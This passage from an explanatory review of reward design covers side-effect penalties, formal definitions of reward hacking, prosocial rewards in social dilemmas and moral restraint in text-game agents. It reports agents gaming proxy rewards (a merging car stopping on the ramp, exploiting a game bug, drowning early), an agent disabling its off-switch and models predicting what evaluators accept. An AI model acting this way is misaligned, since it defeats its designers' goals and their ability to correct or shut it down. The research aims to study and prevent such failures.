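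Singh and colleagues' rule on distant enemies in Craftax also counts something other than the harm it targets, because it uses a five-tile limit as a proxy for threat. They acknowledge that an agent that shoots back at a distant archer counts as the aggressor. An agent also loses no reward for killing a harmless creature four tiles away.

### Penalising change, and what to compare it with

Designers who can't list every harm sometimes penalise any change the agent makes to its surroundings. They then have to decide what to compare the present state with.

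The simplest way to penalize side effects is to compare the current state with the starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested this in a grid where sushi travelled along a conveyor belt while the agent walked to a goal. An agent with only the task reward usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8, on a scale where higher is better. With two of the penalties based on the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, because those penalties counted the belt's normal movement as a change that the agent could prevent.

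A designer can instead penalize differences between the present and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing all along. Suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a change and is penalized. The agent can collect the reward, then remove the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) includes this as one of its test cases.

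Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevents this, because putting the vase back then counts as a change. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. In another test case from the same work, an agent is shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The penalty depends on how much the agent could earn if it received a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.9, disabling the switch at once makes that total 10. Doing nothing for one step leaves it at 9, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, even though the agent will be shut down if it keeps doing nothing. The suggested remedy is to simulate both choices forward until the shutdown would take effect, which requires a model of the world.

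The "no worse than before" version of the caring coefficients has a similar gap. A robot that empties someone's basket in the morning and refills it before it finishes loses no reward, even though the owner went hungry all day.

### Never finishing

The caring coefficients can also give an agent a reason never to finish, and whether they do depends on the size of the weight. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the others can expect −L once the agent has finished, and c₂ is the social weight on their returns. An agent that finishes on step k then earns:

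−1/(1 − γ) + γᵏ × (1/(1 − γ) − c₂ × L)

The first term is the total for wandering forever. If c₂ × L is below 1/(1 − γ), the bracket is positive and the agent does better by finishing sooner. Above that limit, each delay raises the total, so the agent does best by never finishing. The limit is 100 when γ = 0.99. For L = 33, the agent then finishes as soon as it can at c₂ = 3 and never finishes at c₂ = 4. Raising the weight c₂ to make the agent more considerate can therefore make it keep everyone else waiting.

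Proposition 1 of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues rules this out if rewards are not discounted, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from every state. A policy with even a small chance of never finishing then has an average total reward of minus infinity, while the policy that always finishes has a finite average.

The proof needs all three conditions:

- With discounting, wandering forever costs no more than 1/(1 − γ), which may be less than the final penalty.
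- If steps cost nothing, wandering forever totals 0, which is better than any negative final term.
- If the agent can reach a place from which it can't finish, no policy has a finite average everywhere, and the comparison fails.

The agent must also keep some weight on its own reward, a condition missing from the proposition. If the designer sets that weight, c₁, to zero to make the agent completely selfless, the agent can wander without losing any reward for the extra steps. Requiring no discounting is also restrictive in practice. For example, Singh and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for most of their Craftax agents.

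### Doing as little as possible

An agent can also avoid penalties by hardly acting, as many agents did in Li and colleagues' café. Pan and colleagues found a stranger case in Riverraid, a game where the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. They rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level. The game kept running, so these agents collected a high reward for surviving without shooting.

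Penalizing each step can make dying early score better than staying alive. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, an agent had to cross an island to a goal, losing 1 point per step. Entering the water also ended the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. The training algorithm ran four attempts from the same starting point and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. When no attempt reached the goal, an agent that drowned early lost fewer points than one that kept walking, so training reinforced drowning early. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs didn't do so reliably.

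Drowning was never the best policy, since reaching the goal earned about 45 points. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains theoretically how such a mediocre option can trap an agent trained with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. If a bad behaviour scores above the agent's current average but below the best behaviour, learning can stall near it. In the café, a beginner that loses 60 points by bumping into people could raise its score to −20 by standing still, and might then never learn to finish. Li and colleagues used a different kind of learning algorithm, so the theory doesn't apply directly, but the incentives have the same structure.

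### Detectors and scores that get the harm wrong

Craftax's built-in achievement flags would make a poor trigger for a penalty because they don't record repeat kills. If a designer used them for a 10-point deduction, only the first kill of each type would be penalized. Suppose each cow is worth 2.5 points. Killing one cow would lose the agent 7.5 points, but killing six would gain it 5, so an agent that could find enough cows would kill as many as possible.

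The flags would also hide how violations are spread across episodes. If the count for an episode can only be 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the average count. An agent that kills one cow in half its episodes and one that kills ten in half would both show an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Singh and colleagues checked that their own detector registered no kills for a policy that never attacked and many for one that always attacked.

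Fitting a score to examples can fail in a less obvious way. Singh and colleagues collected episodes from trained agents and described each by its task return and its total penalty. They used their own rule to choose the better episode in each pair, then trained a small neural network u to give that episode the higher score. The training maximised:

log σ(u(better episode) − u(worse episode))

This worked for the rules on killing and on wood, where the examples included episodes with up to 11 and 26 violations respectively. The fitted score dropped sharply at the first violation and kept falling with each further one. In the examples for the rule on distant enemies, no episode had more than one violation, so the network had no information about worse episodes. At a task return of 40, it scored three violations at −21.9 and one at −26.2. An agent that had already broken the rule once could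 therefore gain 4.3 points by breaking it twice more.

The rule that labelled the pairs was sound, but the examples came from agents that rarely misbehaved. Singh and colleagues recommend fitting a score only to data that contain violations. Their network took only two numbers as input, so they might also have been able to repair it by adding made-up episodes with several violations.

### When a higher score can mean a worse result

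Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave these failures a formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Suppose the true reward in the orchard deducts 1 point for every apple the neighbour loses. If the agent takes the neighbour's apples unseen, its expected return is 12 under the proxy but only 2 under the true reward. If it takes only its own apples, its expected return is 6 under both. Switching from the second behaviour to the first raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

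Leaving something out of the reward doesn't always make the agent's preferences conflict with the designer's. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the robot and the owner never have opposite preferences between two sets of rooms, since cleaning the kitchen can at most make up for skipping one rewarded room.

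But this safety disappears once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else, it scores 0.5 on both rewards. If it cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's reward, so the two rewards rank these two behaviors in opposite order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The reasoning is simplest for an agent that picks a whole policy at random before it starts. Suppose the two rewards agree on the best and the worst policy, and let a 40% mixture be one that picks the best policy 40% of the time and the worst policy otherwise. If some other policy scores the same as a 40% mixture on the proxy but the same as a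 60% mixture on the true reward, then a 50% mixture beats it on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. So if the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, each policy must score the same as the same mixture on both rewards, and the two rankings are identical.

The theorem still holds when we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness. If the agent has a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the designer still has to find it. The theorem implies that a task reward with a few hand-written penalties is almost always hackable when judged against everything the designer cares about.

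Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable reward doesn't necessarily lead to hacking. Their strict definition also counts harmless disagreements, where a policy does worse on the proxy but better on the true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot could in theory score badly on its proxy by solving climate change, but nobody expects it to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

A more recent definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), is closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy in the orchard is to take everything openly. The count of observed thefts then matches the neighbour's losses perfectly, because the agent never hides.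 Training with the penalty produces an agent that waits, collects 4 fewer apples and leaves the neighbour no better off. This counts as hacking however little weight the designer gives the neighbour.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to revise a faulty reward. Its main guarantee is that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. If the reference agent takes every apple, an agent that does the same still meets this guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent against a set of plausible rewards, so that it can't rely on the faults of any one of them. In the orchard, this would help only if some reward in the set counted the apples missing from the neighbour's trees.

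### Why a penalty can stop working

An agent can exploit a faulty reward only if it finds the faulty behaviour, so a penalty that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. Pan and colleagues studied this with an automated car that had to merge onto a busy road. The true reward favoured short average journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. With small networks, the car merged and slowed the other cars slightly, but with larger networks it stopped on the ramp and left its passengers stuck.

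A proxy such as average speed can improve even when one car never arrives. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and a merging car would slow them to 28 and join them at that speed. The average with the merge is 28. If the car stops on the ramp instead, the others keep going at 30 and the average, counting the stopped car, is 600/21, or about 28.6.

For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Longer training can also make an agent more capable, and one Riverraid proxy that did no harm as networks grew appears to have lowered the true reward after enough training. A designer who tests a penalty on a small agent, or early in training, could therefore miss the problem.

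Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward didn't give much warning either. The correlation was positive in most cases where hacking occurred, and it was stronger early in training. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

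Two papers extend the question to language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that hacking worsens with capability because a reward compresses a complicated goal into one number. Different behaviours then receive the same score, and stronger training pushes the agent towards whichever is easiest. For example, an agent that leaves its neighbour's apples alone and one that takes them unseen both record zero violations. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that compression alone doesn't cause hacking, because a single number can still rank outcomes well for a particular task. Hacking occurs when the reward leaves something out or gives it the wrong value, and the agent can exploit the error.

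The evidence on model size is mixed. In one test environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold much like Pan and colleagues'. Visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed measurable signs of predicting what their evaluator would accept. Safety behaviour could partly stop a model from using these predictions to hack, so a model that doesn't hack may still be able to. But in Çağatan and Zhao's supervised grid, the larger model scored higher on both measures. The hidden score was about 10 in the better runs with 7 billion parameters and about 25 with 14 billion. The visible reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden score at both sizes, so the larger model was safer but the reward still overstated how safe it was.

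### Why simple penalties often work

Hand-written penalties succeed in many experiments. The 100-point deduction for harming the cat reduced harm, and a 10-point deduction nearly eliminated the killing of harmless animals in Craftax. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no damage as networks grew, including the one that penalised shooting in Riverraid. Apart from the agents that found the bug, larger networks flew better, so they shot less and survived longer. They also passed more checkpoints, which raised the game score that served as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that, with some care, designers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

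A penalty works when some harmless policy that the agent can learn earns more modified reward than any harmful policy it can find. The orchard penalty fails this test at every c, because taking the apples unseen earns 12 and honesty earns 6. Bussmann and colleagues' cat penalty passes. The simulation's collision rule determines when the robot has harmed the cat, so the robot can't harm it undetected. The robot also earns its reward by surviving, so it gains nothing by ending the episode early, and it can learn to dodge. The Craftax penalty has similar advantages, since the detector catches nearly every kill and the agent can grow crops instead.

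These detectors are reliable because a simulator records every collision and death. Outside a simulator, a detector is likely to miss some harm. Suppose the neighbour later discovers a share q of the apples taken unseen, and the designer deducts c for each one discovered. Waiting then earns 12 − 10qc on average, so honesty earns more once q × c exceeds 0.6. If the neighbour discovers half the thefts, c has to exceed 1.2, and if the neighbour discovers one in ten, it has to exceed 6. A larger deduction can therefore make up for a detector that misses some of the harm, but not for one that never registers it. The larger deduction also penalises each mistake more heavily while the agent is still learning, which can teach it to do nothing.

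## When can a prosocial reward raise the agent's own score?

A prosocial reward can't raise the task return of a perfectly trained agent if the other parties follow fixed policies. If they are also learning, they may change their behaviour in response to the agent's restraint, and the agent can gain more than it gave up. The outcome depends largely on whether a selfish partner does better by returning the agent's cooperation or by exploiting it.

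### Two games with different temptations

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), each player either defects, which earns them 1 point, or cooperates, which gives the other player 3. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its partner's.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
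| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Foraging is safe, but hunting earns a reward only if both players hunt.

| Stag Hunt | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Agent forages | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Selfish learners can end up with 1 point each in both games, although both players could earn more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 1 extra point whatever its partner does. If only one agent cooperates, it gets 0 while its partner gets 4, and the partner has no reason to change.

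In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner hunts earns 2 by hunting and only 1 by foraging. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both players hunt, and in the other, both forage. An agent that hunts alone loses points at first but gives a selfish partner a reason to start hunting.

### How one hunter can bring in another

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied the case where a designer controls only one of the players. Their prosocial agent learns from the reward (1 − α) × r + α × r_other, which is equivalent to a social weight of α/(1 − α).

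A player hunts if it thinks its partner is likely enough to hunt as well. If p is that probability, a selfish player in the table above expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts when p is at least 0.75. For a prosocial player, the threshold is:

p* = ((m − g) − α(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c)

Here h is the payoff when both hunt, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the other hunts, and m when both forage. At α = 0.5, the player weighs its own and its partner's payoffs equally, and the threshold falls to (3 − 1.5)/4 = 0.375. Foraging becomes less attractive because it may leave the partner hunting alone.

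Suppose both players start with p = 0.7, and after each round they move their estimates a fifth of the way towards what the other player did. Two selfish players both forage in every round and earn 1 point each time. If one player instead has α = 0.5, it hunts alone in the first round and gets −2. Its selfish partner's estimate rises to 0.76, so both players hunt from the second round. After the first round, the prosocial player is 3 points behind the score it would have had if it were selfish. It catches up by 1 point per round and is ahead from the fifth round.

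A lower starting estimate can prevent this. At p = 0.5, the prosocial player hunts alone twice, its estimate falls below 0.375, and it stops hunting, having lost 6 points with no gain. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's α widens the range of starting estimates that lead to joint hunting. At α = (m − g)/(c − g), hunting becomes at least as good as foraging whatever the partner does. In this example that value is 1, so the player would have to ignore its own payoff completely.

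They then trained pairs of agents with a policy-gradient method, using the payoffs in the table but varying the loss from hunting alone. Selfish pairs did poorly when that loss was large. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though some pairs still failed to hunt.

With more players, a single agent's influence depends on how the agents are connected. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little influence.

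Even a fully prosocial group failed in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5. More effort lowers a player's own reward, and each player receives a benefit that depends on the lowest effort in the group. An agent that raises its effort above the lowest level loses reward and helps nobody, so counting others' rewards gives it little reason to do so.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested multi-step games on a 5 × 5 grid. In one, plants matured over time. Picking a young plant gave 1 point to the picker, while picking a mature one gave 2 points to both players. Giving one agent a prosocial reward raised that agent's own score, because once it left plants to mature, its partner could easily learn to wait too.

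Making only one agent prosocial helped little in the grid version of the Stag Hunt. The stag followed the nearest player, so an untrained agent usually met it alone and learned to avoid it. Neither agent could discover that hunting together was rewarded unless both happened to reach the stag at the same moment. Making both agents prosocial worked better, since each then had a reason to protect the other. A prosocial reward may do little good when agents rarely reach the better outcome it favours by exploring.

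### How much reward agents must exchange

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the incentives of both players have to change. Willis and colleagues propose a contract in which each player keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. If the players keep 70%, the amounts they have after the exchange are:

| After exchanging 30% | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.2, 2.8 |
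| Agent defects | 2.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns the agent 0.2 more whatever its partner does. Both players therefore cooperate, and each one's task return rises from 1 to 3. If each player instead keeps 80% of its own reward, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3.2 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so defecting still earns more.

A player who defects gains 1 point and keeps a share s of it. Its partner loses 3 points, and the player would have received a share 1 − s of those. The player's gain and loss are equal when s = 3(1 − s), or s = 3/4, so the players must exchange slightly more than a quarter of their rewards to make cooperation the better choice. Willis and colleagues call this threshold value of s the symmetrical self-interest level. It is 2/3 in their versions of the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Chicken, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator, but both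 players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

Playing the game a fixed number of times doesn't change the threshold for rational players. In the last round, they have no later rounds to influence, so they play it as they would a single game. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Players in larger groups may have to exchange a larger share of their reward. Willis and colleagues built a three-player version in which each cooperator's 3 points are split equally between the other two players. Each player can keep at most 3/5 of its reward and gives 1/5 to each of the others. The social weight is still 1/3, as with two players. Extending the same payoffs to seven players also gives a weight of 1/3, but each player has to give away two thirds of its reward.

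Players can give away less of their reward if the contract reflects who benefits from whose cooperation. In another three-player version, the players form a circle, and each cooperator's 3 points go only to the next player. With equal sharing, each player must again keep no more than 3/5 of its reward. If each player instead shares only with the one whose cooperation benefits it, each can keep up to 3/4.

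These thresholds make cooperation the best choice once the players have signed the contract. A player would still prefer to receive shares of the others' rewards without giving up any of its own, so the contract has to bind everyone. The reward must also be transferable and worth the same to every player. A designer who trains all the agents can impose the exchange directly, but separate owners would need a way to enforce it.

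### Thresholds in games with seven agents

For games too complicated for a payoff table, Willis and colleagues estimated the threshold by training agents on Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent test games. In Commons Harvest, the apple-picking game, they first trained one agent and then added players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apple patches growing, but groups of five to seven stripped them bare, probably because each agent in a larger group still gained the whole value of an apple but bore a smaller share of the lost regrowth.

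The researchers then made agents share more of their rewards and looked for the largest fraction agents could keep without the group's reward falling significantly below the highest level measured.

| Game | Largest share each agent can keep | Social weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | Between 0.29 and 0.33 | Between 0.33 and 0.4 |
| Clean Up | Between 0.25 and 0.29 | Between 0.4 and 0.5 |

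The Clean Up estimate depends on the statistical cutoff. When agents kept 0.29, the difference from the best result had a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1, so they counted the 0.29 result as worse. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the estimated range would have been the same as for Commons Harvest. The difference between the two games is also uncertain because each had only five training runs.

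To test whether restraint raised an agent's own task return, Willis and colleagues mixed agents trained with and without reward sharing. In Commons Harvest, the group's total return rose with each restrained agent, but an agent always earned more by being greedy, however many others were restrained. Each agent therefore gained from sharing because it changed the behaviour of the other six, and an agent that was the only one to adopt the prosocial reward would have earned less.

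Even the cooperative groups fell well short of the best possible outcome. Seven agents that shared their rewards collected fewer apples in total than one trained agent collected alone. Changing the reward removed much of the incentive to overharvest, but the agents still had trouble coordinating.

### When guilt works and when envy works

Hughes and colleagues tested their two inequity-aversion penalties, guilt for being ahead and envy for being behind, in two five-player games. These games, Cleanup and Harvest, are much like Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Cleanup is a public-goods game, where someone has to give up some of their own reward to provide something everyone shares. Harvest is a commons game, where agents must hold back from using up a shared resource. In both games, an agent can fine another, which takes 1 point from itself and 50 from its target.

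| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement when most of the group has it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others to pick. When every agent in a group had the guilt penalty, two cleaned consistently and the group's return was high. This worked only if most of the group had the penalty, because selfish agents could pick the apples and leave the cleaning to others. Envy leads agents to fine those who are ahead, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

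In Harvest, the agents have to hold back from picking, and the guilt penalty is a poor signal of when they should, because it changes with each agent's recent luck in finding apples even if nobody is overharvesting. An envious agent fines others as they get ahead of it, which is usually when they are taking too many apples. A single envious agent was enough to keep the apples growing.

Each fine removed 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples, so the group's return rose by much less than its apple harvest. Hughes and colleagues mainly report results for the whole group, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that every agent earned more than it would have in a selfish group.

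The timing of the penalty also matters. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefits disappeared. A selfish act in these games pays immediately, but the damage appears much later, when fewer apples grow, so a learning agent struggles to connect the two. A prompt penalty gives the agent an early signal of the damage, or leads another agent to fine the selfish agent at the right moment. If the penalty arrives late, the agent may associate it with whatever it is doing by then.

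The same preferences can lower an agent's own score when the other agent cannot respond. In one of Hughes and colleagues' smaller games, two agents were in separate rooms and one had all the apples. It could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other room. Selfish agents didn't press the button, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although this could only lower their own task return. In another game, an agent could destroy the apples of a partner that had more. Envious agents did so, which harmed their partners without earning the envious agents anything.

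### When the agents are unequal

Comparing rewards can mislead agents when their opportunities differ. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a loyal partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. The betrayed partner has the higher reward, so an inequity-aversion formula penalises it for being ahead.

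Demir and colleagues studied this problem in a version of Harvest with ten agents. Half earned 1.5 points per apple and half earned 0.5, and any agent could zap another out of the game for 25 steps. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they received large envy penalties and stopped moving. With the reward that targets an equal split, based on social value orientation, the low-reward agents singled out the high-reward agents to zap because this narrowed the gap in points.

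The proposed remedy compares how well each agent is doing within its own range:

normalised reward = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

Here e is the agent's fading total of recent rewards, and e_min and e_max are its lowest and highest values so far in the episode. In the prison example, using each prisoner's worst and best possible outcomes as e_min and e_max gives the betrayer a score of 1 and the betrayed partner 0, so the comparison now correctly ranks the betrayer as better off. Demir and colleagues also let the designer give a larger prosocial weight to agents with more influence. Instead of requiring every agent to see everyone's rewards, their method uses estimates that agents pass on when they meet.

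With these changes, high-reward and low-reward agents in Harvest both took part, and the targeted zapping disappeared. In Coins, an agent earns a point by taking a coin of the other agent's colour, but this makes the other agent lose more than a point on average. Ordinary learners took every coin and averaged about zero, while agents with the revised inequity-aversion reward learned to collect only coins of their own colour and earned higher returns. The revised rewards also led to cooperation faster when the agents differed in what their actions could do.

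However, normalising by past experience can hide deprivation that lasts for the whole episode. If others take almost all the apples, one agent's recent total might never rise above 0.5. When it reaches 0.5, its normalised reward is 1, the same as that of an agent that has plenty of apples and is doing as well as it ever has.

### What selfish partners can take

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent if any part of the game resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even in a Stag Hunt, the agent does better by being selfish if its partner doesn't adapt. In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) measured how agents negotiating contracts fared against different partners.

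Two agents had to agree on which of six clauses to include. Each clause had a positive or negative value for each agent, and neither agent could see the other's values. They exchanged up to 30 offers. Selfish agents received the points they negotiated. Prosocial agents received their points only if both sides scored above zero and no other deal could raise one side's score without lowering the other's. Otherwise they lost half a point. This reward differs from a social weight because a prosocial agent gains nothing extra when its partner's share of a good deal increases.

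The table gives average scores as fractions of the maximum of 12 points. The best possible deals would have averaged 0.70 for each agent.

| Pairing | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial agents, trained together | 0.65 | 0.66 | 96% |
| Two selfish agents, trained together | 0.54 | 0.69 | 88% |
| Prosocial and selfish, trained together | 0.55 | 0.73 | 92% |
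| Prosocial and selfish, trained separately | 0.44 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Two selfish agents, trained separately | 0.42 | 0.48 | 59% |

A prosocial agent that had trained with another prosocial agent scored 0.65 with its usual partner but only 0.44 against an unfamiliar selfish one, which scored 0.75. An unfamiliar selfish agent did slightly worse against that same opponent, scoring 0.42, because the two failed to agree in 41% of negotiations. A prosocial agent that had trained against a selfish partner did better than either, scoring 0.50. The payoffs resemble the game of Chicken, where an agent does best by being selfish if the other side gives way, but giving way is better than having both sides refuse.

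Sunder and colleagues also had 38 people negotiate with the agents. The two prosocial agents had average scores of 0.57 and 0.58, and the two selfish agents 0.58 and 0.61. The people scored about 0.6 against the prosocial agents and about 0.4 against the selfish ones. A prosocial reward therefore lowered the agent's own score slightly, if at all, while the people it negotiated with scored much higher. Each agent played only 114 games against people, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

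### Noise and neglected tasks

Adding other agents' rewards also makes the agent's reward more variable, which can slow learning, as Peysakhovich and Lerer note. Much of what happens to the other agents has nothing to do with the agent's own actions.

Suppose seven agents' task rewards are independent and have the same variance. If each agent's modified reward adds the other six agents' rewards with a social weight of 0.4, its variance is 1 + 6 × 0.4² = 1.96 times that of its task reward. With a weight of 1, the variance is 7 times as large. To measure the effect of an action that changes only its own task reward as precisely as it could without the social term, an agent would need about twice as much experience with a weight of 0.4 and seven times as much with a weight of 1.

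This may help explain a result from Willis and colleagues, who trained agents alone before placing them in groups. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, the agents did best when they kept the threshold share of their rewards, and slightly worse when they divided all rewards equally. A weight on others' rewards that is just large enough to make cooperation worthwhile can therefore work better than full sharing, even if the designer cares only about the group's total.

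Shared rewards can also lead agents to neglect their own task, either by leaving the work to others or by doing only the prosocial work. Hughes and colleagues note that rewarding agents for work they didn't do becomes a bigger problem with more agents.

Sometimes agents fail to cooperate only because they haven't learned that cooperating would raise their own scores. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among everyone. In a group of five, the eater of a green mushroom immediately gets only 0.4 points. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so the eater also earns points later when others eat the extra green ones.

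Agents trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that began alone, when a green mushroom was worth 2 points to them, kept eating green ones as Willis and colleagues added players. Adding players gradually was enough to make these agents earn more, even though their reward was entirely selfish.

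## Do language-model agents show the same trade-off?

A language-model agent chooses its actions with help from a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. These agents can also lose task success when designers discourage harm, and the loss varies as widely as it does in grid worlds. In two collections of text games, agents trained with a harm penalty kept over 90% of their score. A reasoning model trained to refuse dangerous questions lost almost half its accuracy on unrelated problems, though for a different reason.

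### Points and harm in old adventure games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) turned 25 text adventures from the games company Infocom into a test of moral behaviour. The player reads descriptions, types commands and earns points for solving puzzles. A team of students spent six months reading the games' source code and labelling events that matter morally. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1. An episode's harm score is the sum of these numbers for all bad acts towards others.

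The games often reward harm. In walkthroughs written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. The player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard in one scene but nothing for helping an old man in another.

The basic agent used a language model, GPT-2, to propose commands, and a second network learned from the game's points which command to choose. Hendrycks and colleagues tried two ways of restraining it. A reward penalty deducted 0.5 points for each immoral action. Policy shaping left the reward unchanged and subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of an immoral action's value, which in effect banned the action. To detect immoral actions, they used either the games' own labels or a language model trained to judge short descriptions of actions.

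| Restraint | Detector | Harm per episode | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty | Language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty | Game labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | Language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | Game labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With the game labels, the reward penalty removed 60% of the harm and lowered the score by about 1%. Policy shaping removed 96% and lowered the score by about 4%. These losses are too small to distinguish from chance, since the scores in individual games rose or fell by up to about 3 percentage points. The reward penalty may have prevented less harm because it was smaller, and a deduction of 0.5 can't deter an act worth a whole point.

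Restraint reduced task performance only a little, partly because much of the harm earned the agent no points. With the language model as detector, policy shaping lowered average harm by 39% according to the paper's table, although the text gives 64%. About half of that drop came from two games, Starcross and Moonmist. In Starcross, the agent earned no points with or without the restraint, so its harmful acts there were not selfish.

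The agents also got through little of the games, since they earned under 4% of the available points. The expert walkthroughs earned all of the points with a harm score of 14.12, even though they include few unnecessary immoral acts. A stronger agent would reach more scenes where harmful acts earn points, so it could lose more points by avoiding them.

An unreliable detector can reduce task success without preventing much harm. The moral language model answered only 63.4% of a set of hard test questions correctly, so Hendrycks and colleagues converted its output into a yes-or-no judgement. When they instead scaled the amount subtracted by the model's raw probability, the agent earned only 3.08% of the points and its harm score was 2.42, both worse than with the yes-or-no version.

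### Restraining an agent during training or afterwards

Pan, Chan and colleagues extended this idea in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of choices. Its labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including deception, theft and killing. They also record how much power the agent gains and when its actions reduce other characters' wellbeing.

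Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of these games to compare two kinds of restraint. One is the "artificial conscience" from the 2023 work. During training, a language model flags harmful actions, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty from their estimated value. Like policy shaping in Jiminy Cricket, this changes the agent's estimates rather than its reward, but the agent still learns its strategy with the penalty in place.

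Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, test-time policy shaping, leaves training alone. They train the agent only on the game's points, then mix its choices with those of a separate classifier:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

P_agent is the probability that the trained agent would choose action a. P_classifier is higher for actions less likely to involve the kind of harm the designer wants to reduce. The mixing weight α ranges from 0, which uses only P_agent, to 1, which uses only P_classifier. Suppose the agent would steal with probability 0.9 and the classifier gives stealing a probability of 0.1. The combined probability of stealing is 0.5 at α = 0.5 and 0.26 at α = 0.8.

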